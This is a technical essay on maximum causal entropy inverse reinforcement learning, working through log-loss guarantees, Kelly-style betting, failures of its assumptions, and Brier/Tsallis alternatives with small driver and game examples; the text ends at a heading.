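| Agent | Loss on first choice | Loss on second choice | Total loss | Agent's causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 7/12, u = 1 | 0.694 | 0.530 | 1.224 | 1.170 |
| p = 2/3, u = 7/8 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 1.224 | 1.224 |
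| p = 1, u = 7/12 | 0.405 | 0.819 | 1.224 | 0.686 |

Only the total loss is constant. The agent who always goes is easy to predict at first and harder afterwards, and the two differences cancel exactly. The theorem does not apply to the second choice alone, where the loss ranges from 0.530 to 0.819 nats.

The loss also varies from one game to the next. If the agent goes and reaches Y, the total loss is 0.539 nats when it picks *b* and 2.485 when it picks *a*. In the single-choice case, two outcomes with the same features always had the same loss, but here the luck term can make their losses differ. The feature is zero both when the agent stays and when it goes but lands in X, yet the total loss is 1.792 nats in the first case and 1.099 in the second.

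### Why the entropy of whole trajectories won't do

It would be simpler to apply the single-choice theorem to complete sequences of states and actions by choosing the policy that makes them most uncertain, but its guarantee would then apply to a forecaster who has to predict the coin flips as well as the choices.

In the stay-or-go game, going adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty from the coin flip, so this method favors going. Its policy goes with probability 3/4 and picks *b* in Y with probability 7/9, which also gives a feature average of 7/24. The expected loss on states and actions together is 1.714 nats against every agent in Γ. Against an agent who goes with probability p, the coin flip accounts for 0.693p of this, so the loss on the actions alone is 1.714 − 0.693p. That is 1.021 nats against the agent who always goes and 1.310 against the one who goes least often. This worst case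 is 0.086 nats higher than the maximum causal entropy policy's.

A related simplification scores each whole trajectory by its reward and its probability under the dynamics, as if the agent could choose among trajectories directly. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an agent who can reach a goal by a safe two-step path or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The flawed model in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome with a penalty of log 2 in reward, so it may predict the shortcut even though the safe path has a much higher expected reward.

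Conditioning on the full sequence of states is no better, because later states reveal earlier actions, just as Y reveals that the agent went.

### The gambler's version

The theorem also has an interpretation in terms of money. In 1956, John Kelly showed how the growth of a gambler's wealth at the races depends on what the gambler knows. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, extended this to information that arrives between races. Before each race, the gambler learns something new and divides all of his wealth among m horses. Permuter and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of wealth grows fastest when the gambler bets in proportion to the true probabilities, given everything revealed so far. If a winning bet pays m times the stake, the greatest expected growth over n races is

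n log m − H(X‖Y),

where X is the sequence of winners and Y the information. (The paper gives these odds as 1/m, but its formula requires a payout of m.)

A gambler who bets according to some other forecast q has an expected growth of n log m minus the expected log loss of q. Each nat of log loss therefore reduces growth by one nat, so minimizing the worst-case loss is the same as maximizing the worst-case growth. In 2011, Ziebart and colleagues stated the guarantee in this form for a gambler who bets at uniform odds on the actions of several players and knows only some constraints on their behavior.

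Suppose a bookmaker doubles any stake placed on the right action in the stay-or-go game. The gambler follows the maximum causal entropy forecast and puts two thirds of her money on "go" and one third on "stay". If the agent reaches Y, she then puts seven eighths on *b*, and in X she splits her money evenly. Her wealth after one game depends on what happens:

| Outcome | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
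| Stay | 2/3 |
| Go, reach X | 4/3 |
| Go, reach Y, pick *b* | 7/3 |
| Go, reach Y, pick *a* | 1/3 |

Her expected growth is 2 ln 2 − 1.224 = 0.162 nats per game, which compounds at about 18% per game over many independent games. She can lose two thirds of her money in a single game, but her long-run growth rate is the same against every agent in Γ, and no other way of betting guarantees a higher rate. Splitting her money evenly at each choice would leave her wealth unchanged, whatever the agent did. Betting according to the whole-trajectory policy would guarantee growth of only about 8% per game. If she knew that the agent always goes, picks *b* in Y with probability 7/12 and chooses evenly in X, she could roughly double her money each game.

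This equivalence holds only if the bookmaker's total payout doesn't depend on the agent's choices. In the commute with the tunnel and the riverside road, if every correct bet doubles the stake, the payout depends on how many choices the driver makes. Anna makes two each day, while Ben usually takes the direct road and makes only one. The forecast's log loss is 1.07 nats a day for both drivers, but the gambler's log wealth grows by 0.32 nats a day against Anna and falls by 0.24 against Ben. Betting evenly would have been safer. Paying three times the stake for a correct bet on the whole route would restore the equivalence, and the gambler's log wealth would grow by 0.03 nats a day against either driver.

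With unequal odds, the gambler should instead look for the behavior in Γ that is closest to the probabilities implied by the odds, because that behavior gives her the smallest advantage over the bookmaker. In 2011, Ziebart introduced a principle of minimum relative causal entropy to find the best worst-case investments when the investor only partly knows how the information and the outcomes affect each other.

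## What must be true for the guarantee to hold?

The proofs for single choices and for sequences both show that the expected loss is a constant minus θ·τ, whatever the agent does within the matching set. We can test each assumption by making it false in the derivation and seeing how the loss changes.

### When the averages are wrong

Suppose the forecaster fits θ to the averages τ, but the agent's true averages are τ′. In the single-choice case, the expected loss is then log Z − θ·τ′ and not the promised log Z − θ·τ. The difference is

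extra loss = θ·(τ − τ′).

The same expression holds for sequences, with E[V(s₁)] in place of log Z. In the bakery example θ is 0.834, so if the driver's true average is 1.4 bakeries per trip instead of 1.5, the expected loss is 0.083 nats above the guaranteed value, or 0.985 instead of 0.901. If the true average is 1.6, the loss is 0.083 nats below it.

Most of that shortfall was unavoidable. A forecaster who knew that the true average was 1.4 could guarantee no better than 0.975 nats. So the wrong forecast accounts for only 0.010 of the 0.083 nats, and the rest comes from a guarantee that was too optimistic. The error in the guarantee grows in proportion to the error in the average, while the extra loss from the wrong forecast grows roughly with the square of that error.

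An error of 0.1 is ordinary. If the driver follows the maximum entropy probabilities, the average over 48 independent trips has a standard error of 0.1. Such errors cause an expected excess loss of about 1/(2n) nats after n trips.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended this accounting to sequences and many features. Classical large-sample theory puts the expected excess loss near d\*/(2n), where d\* is an effective number of features. They proved that, with high probability, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large enough. Earlier results gave only 1/√n. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent behaves exactly like the model, d\* is the number of features. Otherwise it also depends on how much the agent's feature totals vary. With a single feature, d\* is 1.55 for the driver who never takes the middle route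 and 0.52 for the one who splits evenly between the last two routes. Like the worst-case guarantee, the result does not require the agent to resemble the model.

The guarantee requires independent trips, but a year of one person's driving is closer to a single long sequence in which each day depends on the last. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) proved high-probability bounds for such sequences in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, but they fit the policy directly to the actions instead of matching features.

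### Matching within a tolerance

A recorded average is almost never exactly right, so the forecaster can allow a margin around it, as in the earlier example with an average between 1.4 and 1.6. *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006) showed that relaxing the constraints this way is equivalent to penalizing the weights.

The game explains why. Let each true average differ from its recorded value τ̂ⱼ by at most βⱼ. Once the forecaster has fixed the weights, Nature does the most harm by lowering every average with a positive weight and raising every average with a negative one. Each of these moves adds βⱼ|θⱼ| to the loss, so the worst case is

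log Z − θ·τ̂ + Σⱼ βⱼ|θⱼ|.

The first two terms are the average log loss on the records. The last term penalizes the size of the weights, because a large weight makes the forecast depend heavily on an average that may be wrong. In the example, where the tolerance is 0.1, θ falls from 0.834 to 0.640. If the forecaster instead receives a penalty that grows with the square of each mismatch, the last term penalizes the squared weights. Chen and Ziebart use the same relaxation for sequences.

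How wide should the tolerance be? Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, gave an answer for single choices with features between 0 and 1. For k features and m independent records, a tolerance of

β = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2m)

contains all the true averages with probability at least 1 − δ. With 22 features, 1,000 records and a 5% risk of failure, β is 0.058. Doubling the number of features raises it only to 0.061, and 2,200 features raise it to 0.075. The fitted forecast's true log loss then exceeds that of any other exponential forecast by at most 2β times the sum of the other forecast's absolute weights. This bound shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but it holds at any sample size and barely notices extra features.

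The region can be tighter if we know how the features are related. For example, if one feature is the square of another, some combinations of errors in their averages are impossible. Dudík and Schapire found that using such facts can improve the bound by a factor of up to eight. Without them, an eightfold improvement would take 64 times as many records.

None of this helps if the driver's habits change, as they would on a diet. A tolerance based on sample size allows for sampling error in the records, but a change of habits can move the average much further.

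### When the dynamics are wrong

Now let the averages be correct but suppose the forecaster computes the soft values with dynamics T̂ when the true dynamics are T. The forecaster's loss on an action subtracts the soft value that T̂ predicts for the next state, while the real next state follows T. The luck terms no longer average to zero, and the expected total loss becomes

E[V(s₁)] − θ·τ + Σₜ E[ E_T V(sₜ₊₁) − E_T̂ V(sₜ₊₁) ].

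The inner expectations are for a given state and action, and the outer one averages over what the agent actually does. Confusing two possible next states doesn't change the loss if they have the same soft value. But the leftover sum generally depends on the agent's choices, so agents with the same feature averages can now have different losses.

In the stay-or-go game, suppose the forecaster believes that going leads to Y 50% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. The soft values of Y and X are ln 8 and ln 2, so each decision to go adds 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 nats to the loss on average. The expected loss is 1.224 + 0.139p, where p is the probability of going. Agents with the demonstrated average of 7/24 now have p between 0.486 and 1, so the loss ranges from 1.292 to 1.363 nats. A forecaster with the right dynamics could have guaranteed a loss of at most 1.293 nats. The unlucky run of 100 games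 discussed earlier also produced an error of 0.139 nats, but more games would not shrink this one as they would that one.

A similar term appears when the dynamics are right but there are too many states to compute the soft values exactly. In *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation* (2015), Huang, Farahmand and colleagues predicted one person's body movements from another's in videos of two people interacting. They described each pose with 819 numbers and estimated the soft values by regression. Their bound on the excess loss has separate terms for the number of demonstrations, the number of simulated sequences and the regression error.

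Sometimes the demonstrator and the learner face different dynamics, as when one car learns from recordings of another. Viano, Huang and colleagues restated the guarantee for this situation in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They require the learner to spend the same share of discounted time in each state as the expert did. The maximum causal entropy policy then still minimizes the worst-case log loss, but the worst case is taken over policies that produce the expert's state frequencies *under the learner's dynamics*, and the loss is also averaged under those dynamics.

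The expert's policy is usually not in that set, because the same policy tends to produce different state frequencies in a different environment. The restated theorem therefore gives no guarantee of how well the model predicts the expert.

Viano and colleagues also bounded the reward a learner loses because of the mismatch. With discount factor γ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is γ/(1−γ)² times the distance between the two sets of dynamics. If γ is 0.9 and the dynamics differ by moving 5% of the probability to the wrong state (a distance of 0.1), the bound is 9, and no policy can earn more than 10 in total. They call the bound tight, but the loss in their supporting example is only γ/(1−γ) times the distance, or 0.9 with the same numbers. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can reach the bound.

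One remedy is to add a second adversary, who takes control with some fixed probability and makes the worst available move. In simulated grid worlds, the standard method's reward fell further as the expert's dynamics moved away from the learner's, while the robust version's reward stayed closer to the ideal. The robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when the dynamics were similar.

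In later work on robust imitation, the adversary also controls the environment. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that several standard families of imitation methods assume the same dynamics in training and use. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), the adversary picks any transition probabilities within a set distance of the originals, and the learner minimizes its worst imitation loss. The expert's policy stays fixed in this game, so the learner is protected only against an unfamiliar environment. The maximum causal entropy theorem protects against unfamiliar behavior in a known environment.

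### When no policy matches

The guarantee requires at least one policy with the demonstrated averages. When the averages come from records of a single choice, such a policy always exists, because the recorded frequencies are themselves a behavior with those averages, but with sequences the condition can easily fail. In the stay-or-go game, an agent who always goes and always picks *b* in Y has a true feature average of 0.5, the highest any policy can reach. Over ten games, such an agent has a 38% chance of landing in Y six or more times, which makes the recorded average at least 0.6. No policy then matches the recorded average, and the fitting algorithm raises θ forever. A tolerance wide enough to include 0.5 restores a matching policy, but keeping θ finite requires a wider one.

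Mismatched dynamics can cause the same problem. Viano and colleagues offer a test for whether a matching policy exists, based on the rank of a system of linear equations. The test can rule out a match but cannot establish one, because the equations allow negative probabilities. If the expert reached Y 80% of the time and the learner's "go" action reaches Y only half the time, the equations have a solution in which the learner goes with probability 1.6 and stays with probability −0.6.

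A subtler difficulty arises when the recorded average is at the edge of the possible range. Suppose a driver passed two bakeries on each of ten recorded days. Matching that average takes an infinite weight, so the theorem holds only as a limiting case, in which the forecast is certain of the third route and the guaranteed loss is zero. But a driver who takes the middle route one day in twenty has a 60% chance of never taking it in ten days, and the forecast's expected loss for that driver is infinite. If the forecast only has to match the average to within 0.1, it gives the middle route a probability of 8%, and the loss when the driver takes that route is 2.5 nats.

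Such edges are common when there are many features. Dudík and colleagues used maximum entropy to map the ranges of North American birds from sightings, and some of their features indicated whether a variable such as temperature exceeded a threshold. If the model has to match enough of these features exactly, it gives zero probability to every temperature at which nobody has recorded the bird.

### How many features to use

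The guarantee still holds if a feature is left out, but more behaviors remain in the matching set, so the guaranteed loss is higher than it could have been. Adding a feature can only shrink the set and lower the guaranteed loss, provided the forecaster knows that feature's average.

Suppose we add a feature to the bakery example that records whether the driver took the middle route. The two averages then determine all three probabilities, so the guaranteed loss drops to the driver's own entropy. For a driver with probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), it falls from 0.901 to 0.802 nats. For a driver with probabilities (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), which are already close to the maximum entropy forecast, it falls by about 0.0002 nats.

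Estimating one more average adds roughly 1/(2n) nats of loss. The feature's benefit exceeds that loss within a few dozen trips for the first driver, but only after about 2,700 trips for the second. So leaving out a feature the driver cares about can improve prediction, as can including one the driver has never thought about. Chen and Ziebart warn that too many constraints overfit limited data and that constraints that are too loose predict poorly.

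A forecaster who tries many features and keeps those that seem to help must still count every candidate in the tolerance formula, including the discarded ones. Because k, the number of candidates, appears only inside a logarithm, a long list is still practical if the forecaster uses the penalty. The penalty also tends to set the weights of useless features to exactly zero.

Some shortcomings of the model are hard to fix by adding another feature. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three routes with equal rewards, where two of the routes overlap for most of their length. The standard model gives each route a probability of one third. But if the overlapping routes differ by only a few yards, a traveler would probably see them as one, and it would be more sensible to give each of them a probability of a quarter and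 the third route a half.

Their solution is to change the entropy. In the version they single out, each state has a positive weight μ(s), which can depend on how much the routes through it overlap, and the model minimizes the worst-case expected value of

−Σₜ μ(sₜ) log q(aₜ|sₜ).

This is log loss with a weight on each state, so mistakes in some states can count more than mistakes in others. If every weight is 1, the guarantee is the original theorem. If the weights differ, the guarantee covers only the weighted loss, and another forecast will generally have a smaller worst-case loss under ordinary log loss.

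The theorem also requires the model's average reward to match that of the demonstrations. Mai and colleagues fit the model by maximizing its ordinary likelihood. That doesn't guarantee a match when the weights differ between states, because the soft values cancel only in the weighted loss. So the theorem might not apply to the fitted model, even if the model forecasts well.

### Which future behavior the guarantee covers

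If the averages and dynamics are right, the guarantee covers any future behavior that has the same expected feature totals and occurs under the same dynamics and distribution of starting states. The future agent need not be the demonstrator or resemble the model.

When the averages describe a group as a whole, the guarantee covers the group's average loss, not the loss for each member or on any single trip. If half the drivers average 1.2 bakeries and the other half 1.8, the forecast fitted to the overall average of 1.5 loses 1.151 nats per trip on the first half and 0.651 on the second, which averages to the guaranteed 0.901.

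The guarantee usually does not cover a changed environment, even if the agent's preferences stay the same, because the feature averages tend to change too. Suppose roadworks close the route with two bakeries. Keeping θ at 0.834 gives a probability of 0.303 to the route with no bakery and 0.697 to the other remaining route. These two routes cannot produce the old average, and the records do not determine the new one. If the driver now always takes the route with no bakery, this forecast has a loss of 1.195 nats per trip, while a forecast that gave each route a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 nats whatever the driver did. To prefer the fitted forecast after the closure, the modeler has to assume that the weights describe something about the driver that the roadworks did not change.

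## Why log loss, and what happens with another loss?

Every guarantee so far is for errors measured in log loss. A forecaster who measures errors differently generally needs a different forecast, and fitting that forecast produces a different reward.

### The case for log loss

In coding and betting, the two applications already described, log loss is the quantity a forecaster wants to minimize. But few people forecast drivers' behavior in order to compress data or place bets, so they usually justify log loss by its more general properties.

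One reason to use log loss is that it rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the three bakery routes have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and her loss is instead 1 minus the probability she gave to the route the driver took. Her expected loss is 0.54 if she reports her beliefs but only 0.40 if she declares the third route certain, so this rule encourages her to exaggerate. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true beliefs always minimizes the expected loss. Log loss is proper, by the information inequality, but so are many other rules. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out that nearly any decision problem can be turned into a proper rule.

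A second property narrows the field. A rule is *local* if the loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The main rival to log loss, the *Brier score*, is proper but not local. If the driver takes route x, it charges

½ Σ_y (1[y = x] − q(y))² = ½ − q(x) + ½ Σ_y q(y)²,

where 1[y = x] is 1 for the route taken and 0 for the others. (Many authors leave out the ½.) Take two forecasts that both give the third route 0.6, and suppose the driver takes it. The Brier score is 0.12 if the forecast split the remaining 0.4 evenly between the other routes, and 0.16 if it put all of it on one of them. The log loss is 0.51 nats either way. Bernardo proved in 1979 that with more than two outcomes, log loss is essentially the only rule that is both proper and local, a result that *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) restates. With two outcomes, one probability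 fixes the other, so every rule is local and the argument has no force.

It isn't obvious that a forecaster of behavior should want a local scoring rule. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favors local rules, but concedes that locality alone does not show whether local or non-local rules are preferable. A local rule gives no credit for near misses. If a driver turns one street later than expected, the log loss depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to that turn. It is the same whether the rest of the probability was on the street before or on a U-turn.

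A better reason to use log loss for sequences is that the log loss on a whole route equals the sum of the log losses on its turns, so it doesn't matter whether the forecaster treats a commute as one choice or several. In the commute with the tunnel and the riverside road, the log-loss forecast gives the tunnel a probability of 0.44 whether the driver chooses once among three routes or chooses again at the junction. The robust Brier forecast gives it 0.433 in the first case and 0.419 in the second.

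The standard complaint against log loss is that it has no upper limit and is very sensitive to small changes in the forecast. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this complaint to Selten. Lowering the probability of an action from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats to the log loss if the action occurs, but only about 0.009 to the Brier score. Whether this is a fault depends on the application. A single GPS glitch that appears to show a car driving through a building can dominate the log loss on a thousand trips. But the heavy penalty is useful when calling a rare action impossible may get somebody hurt.

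### One dangerous action

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross the street that the driver uses on the first route, which passes no bakery. Waiting for the driver to pass has a loss of 1, for the delay, and a collision has a loss of 20. The robot's operator knows only that the driver passes 1.8 bakeries per trip on average.

The log-loss forecast for that average is about (0.026, 0.147, 0.826). Under this forecast, the expected cost of crossing is 0.53, so the robot should cross. But a driver with the same average might take the first route as often as one day in ten, which would raise the expected cost of crossing to 2. An operator who wants to minimize the worst-case expected cost should make the robot wait.

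The theorem still holds, because it limits the total log loss, not the error in any particular probability. If only one action matters, the operator can skip maximizing entropy and calculate the highest probability that any behavior in the matching set gives to that action. Log loss suits a forecaster whose predictions will serve many purposes, not all known in advance, because it heavily penalizes false certainty. When the actual loss from errors is known, using that loss is better than using log loss.

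### An entropy for every loss

Grünwald and Dawid showed how to repeat the whole argument for a known cost. Let L(x,d) be the loss from decision d when the agent does x. They define the entropy that belongs to this loss as

H(P) = min over d of E_P[L(X,d)],

the expected loss of someone who knows P and makes the best decision. If the decision is a forecast and the loss is log loss, this is ordinary entropy, also called Shannon entropy. The robot's version is the smaller of 1 and 20 times the probability of the first route.

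Their general result is that, if the matching set is convex and some fairly broad conditions hold, maximizing this entropy gives Nature's best move, and some best response to that move is a robust decision. The simplest case has finitely many outcomes, a bounded loss and a closed set of possible loss profiles. The table applies the result to the bakery example with an average of 1.5. "Zero-one loss" is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

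| Loss | Its entropy | Most uncertain behavior | Robust decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −Σ p log p | (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | Forecast these probabilities |
| Brier score | ½(1 − Σ p²) | (0.083, 0.333, 0.583) | Forecast these probabilities |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − largest p | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Guess the third route at least two times in three, otherwise the middle one |
| Squared error in the number of bakeries | Variance | (0.25, 0, 0.75) | Predict 1.5 |

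"Most uncertain" is therefore defined only relative to a loss. For example, the driver with the greatest variance, who never takes the middle route, has the lowest Shannon entropy of any driver in the matching set.

In the zero-one row, the most uncertain behavior, (0, 0.5, 0.5), has more than one best response, and not all of them are robust. A forecaster who copies that behavior, guessing the middle and third routes equally often, can be wrong 62.5% of the time, while one who always guesses the third route is wrong at most half the time. Grünwald and Dawid warn that maximizing the entropy is not always enough to find a robust forecast. This problem does not arise with log loss or the Brier score, because the only best response to P is to forecast P.

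### The Brier score and actions with probability zero

The Brier forecast is easy to find by hand. An equalizer again needs evenly spaced losses on the three routes, which under log loss made the probabilities exponential. The Brier score subtracts q(x) itself, so here the probabilities must be evenly spaced too:

(1/3 − c, 1/3, 1/3 + c).

The average is 1 + 2c, and setting it to 1.5 gives c = 1/4 and the forecast (1/12, 4/12, 7/12). Its losses on the three routes are 0.646, 0.396 and 0.146. The average loss is 0.271 for a driver who splits evenly between the last two routes, and also for one who never takes the middle route.

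If the average is 1.8, the same formula gives c = 0.4 and a probability of −0.067 for the first route. The formula gives a negative probability whenever the average exceeds 5/3. The entropy is then greatest at the edge of the matching set, where the first route has probability zero, and the forecast is (0, 0.2, 0.8). This forecast is no longer an equalizer. Its expected loss is 0.16 against a driver who never takes the first route and 0.12 against one who takes it one day in ten. The guarantee still holds because the expected loss never exceeds 0.16 for any driver with this average.

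The next table compares the worst cases of the log-loss and Brier forecasts under both losses.

| Average | Forecast | Worst log loss | Worst Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Log loss: (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 0.901 | 0.291 |
| 1.5 | Brier: (0.083, 0.333, 0.583) | 1.025 | 0.271 |
| 1.8 | Log loss: (0.026, 0.147, 0.826) | 0.536 | 0.162 |
| 1.8 | Brier: (0, 0.2, 0.8) | infinite | 0.160 |

At 1.8, a forecaster who cares about the Brier score but uses the log-loss forecast gives up almost nothing, while the opposite mistake can be infinitely costly. Someone unsure which loss applies should probably use log loss here. (The robot's operator has even more reason to avoid the Brier forecast, which says that the dangerous route never happens.)

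Log loss is also convenient because maximum likelihood agrees with feature matching. Grünwald and Dawid show that this agreement can fail with the Brier score. In bakery terms, their case is a driver who takes the first route 10% of the time and the third 90%, for an average of 1.8. The robust forecast for that average, (0, 0.2, 0.8), has an expected Brier score of 0.12 against this driver. But (0, 0.05, 0.95), the robust forecast for an average of 1.95, has a better score of 0.0975. A modeler who picks the forecast with the best score on the records therefore gets the wrong average.

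Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, carried the Brier version over to sequences. They replace causal entropy with *causal Tsallis entropy*,

W(π) = ½ E[Σₜ (1 − π(aₜ|sₜ))],

with a discount on later steps that the formula omits. The policy that maximizes it subject to feature matching has the form

π(a|s) = max(Q(s,a) − c(s), 0),

where c(s) is whatever threshold makes the probabilities sum to 1. (A scale factor multiplies the entropy in the paper. Here it is 1.) This rule is called *sparsemax*. At an average of 1.8, the fitted weight is 0.6 per bakery, so the three routes have Q = 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The threshold is 0.4, and subtracting it leaves 0.2 and 0.8 for the last two routes and nothing for the first.

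Their Theorem 5 states that this policy minimizes the worst-case expected Brier score. In the proof, a minimax theorem lets the players swap turns because the score is quadratic in the forecast and linear in how often Nature's agent takes each action in each state. A forecaster who moves second copies Nature's policy, which leaves Nature to maximize W. As printed, the theorem imposes feature matching on the forecaster instead of on Nature, which must be a slip. In the bakery example with an average of 1.5, the printed game would give (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), which does not maximize the entropy.

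The cancellation from the log-loss proof also proves the same theorem. When the sparsemax policy is the forecast, the Brier score of any action it gives positive probability is exactly V(s) − Q(s,a), where V is the Tsallis version of the soft value. For an action with probability zero, the score is at most V(s) − Q(s,a). The V terms cancel along the sequence as before, so the forecast's expected total score is at most E[V(s₁)] − θ·τ against any agent in the matching set. It equals this bound when the agent follows the sparsemax policy, and since the Brier score is proper, no other forecast has a lower expected score against that agent.

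Lee and colleagues wanted some actions to get zero probability because ordinary maximum causal entropy can spread a lot of probability over actions an expert would never take. Suppose one good action has a soft value 5 units above each of 100 bad ones. Each bad action gets a probability of only 0.4%, but together they get 40%, whereas sparsemax gives them all zero. In four simulated movement tasks, the Tsallis method earned more reward than its competitors on three and roughly tied with one competitor on the fourth. This is decent evidence that the method imitates well, but the tests measured reward rather than forecasting error, and the policies were mixtures of bell curves over continuous actions, which never rule any action out completely.

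### The same behavior, a different reward

The observer chooses the loss according to whether she is placing bets, steering a robot or compressing records, and the driver need not know that she exists. Yet the loss determines the entropy, and the entropy determines the fitted reward.

*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) makes this explicit for a model that reproduces the observed policy π exactly. With Shannon entropy, one reward that explains the policy is log π(a|s). With Tsallis entropy, it is π(a|s) plus a term that is the same for every action in the state. The paper's general formula is the negative of the scoring rule that Grünwald and Dawid construct from the same entropy. So the recovered reward of an action is minus the observer's loss when she forecasts the policy correctly and then sees that action.

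The difference can change the apparent preferences themselves, not only their scale. The driver from the start of this section has probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and an average of 1.5 bakeries. If we add the middle-route feature from the previous section, the averages fix all three probabilities. Both methods then forecast the probabilities exactly, but they recover different rewards.

| | Log loss | Brier score |
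|---|---|---|
| Reward of the middle route minus the first | 1.099 | 0.20 |
| Reward of the third route minus the first | 1.792 | 0.50 |
| Weight per bakery | 0.896 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the middle route | 0.203 | −0.05 |

The log-loss fit implies that the driver likes the middle route for more than its bakery, while the Brier fit implies that the driver slightly dislikes it. Rescaling the losses cannot remove this disagreement, because the two fits differ in sign. The difference would matter to anyone choosing for the driver between the middle route and a coin flip between the other two, since the log-loss reward is higher for the middle route (1.099 against an average of 0.896) and the Brier reward is higher for the coin flip (0.25 against 0.20).

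This driver is a convenient example because the two fits disagree on the sign. Within the matching set, that happens only for drivers who take the first route between about 8% and 12% of the time. For the others, the fits agree on the sign but generally disagree on how much a bakery is worth relative to the middle route. Even so, both columns of the table describe the same driver.

### Is log loss special because people choose noisily?

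A defender of log loss can reply that its reward is the right one because the log-loss model fits a plausible account of how people choose, in which they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the entropy term as a model of the expert's bounded rationality.

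That may be a good description of people, but it is a claim about the agent, and none of the arguments from codes, bets, honesty or locality supports it. Suppose the driver chooses by sparsemax, with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three routes, which gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Those probabilities are still the best forecast for an observer scored by log loss, but if she reads her fitted weights as preferences, she will get the sign of the middle route wrong. Likewise, an observer with good reasons to use the Brier score would misread the preferences of a driver who follows the log-loss model. The right entropy for forecasting therefore depends on the observer's loss function, whereas recovering preferences requires one that matches how the driver chooses.

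General facts about human error don't specifically support Shannon entropy either. Sparsemax also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. If drivers occasionally took every route, however bad, that would be evidence against sparsemax, but it wouldn't specifically support Shannon entropy, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a wide class of "steep" alternatives that also keep every probability above zero.

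The choice of loss also affects how much behavior can reveal about rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a standard result about how precisely a policy determines its reward depends on Shannon entropy and generally fails for Tsallis entropy. For example, if the driver with probabilities (0, 0.2, 0.8) has rewards of 0.6 and 1.2 for the last two routes, sparsemax gives the first route probability zero for any reward of 0.4 or less, so the driver's behavior doesn't reveal how low that reward is.

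Data can sometimes distinguish the two models, but only if the driver's options change. Suppose a driver takes three routes with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and roadworks close the third. The log-loss reward with its choice rule predicts that the driver will take the first route 25% of the time, while the Brier reward with sparsemax predicts 40%. A few dozen trips after the closure would start to show which prediction is closer.

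## Is guarding against the worst case a good reason to choose a model?

The theorem identifies the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss, but a forecaster may not care about the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid say early in their paper that they neither advocate nor criticize the maximum entropy principle. They think their result might count as a justification for people who already accept minimax reasoning over a set of distributions. They add that minimax methods have their own problems, and that their generalization inherits a known conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating (they cite Seidenfeld and Uffink). One referee told them that they had not resolved the conflict but "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

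### Drivers are not adversaries

A driver who passes bakeries on the way to work is not trying to raise anyone's log loss. Suppose the forecaster has studied other commuters who average 1.5 bakeries, and they mostly avoid the middle route, with combined choice frequencies of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). If the new driver comes from the same population, forecasting those frequencies gives an expected loss of 0.802 nats per trip, compared with 0.901 for the maximum entropy forecast. The safer forecast therefore adds 0.099 nats per trip to the expected loss, to guard against drivers the forecaster has good reason to think are rare.

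We can calculate this price for any set of beliefs. Let P̄ be the average of all the habits she thinks the driver might have, weighted by how likely she finds each one. P̄ belongs to Γ because Γ is convex. By her own lights, the best forecast for the next trip is P̄ itself, with an expected loss of H(P̄), so the maximum entropy forecast costs her an extra

H(P\*) − H(P̄).

If she considers every driver on the segment equally likely, P̄ is (0.125, 0.25, 0.625), and using the maximum entropy forecast instead adds about 0.001 nats per trip to her expected loss. So the objection has little force when the forecaster has only vague beliefs. It matters when she knows a lot, provided that what she knows is true. If the new driver splits evenly between the last two routes, her forecast of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) loses 0.428 nats per trip more than the maximum entropy forecast.

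She can also use background knowledge and still have a guarantee. Suppose her earlier forecast for commuters in general was (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which has an average of 1.3, and she then learns that this driver averages 1.5. Grünwald and Dawid show that the member of Γ with the smallest divergence from a reference forecast minimizes the worst-case loss *relative to* that reference. Here that member is (0.205, 0.090, 0.705), and its expected loss is 0.026 nats per trip lower than the old forecast's for every driver in Γ. This approach is sensible, but it only guarantees an improvement over the old forecast, so if that forecast was terrible, the new one may be only slightly better.

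### Loss or regret?

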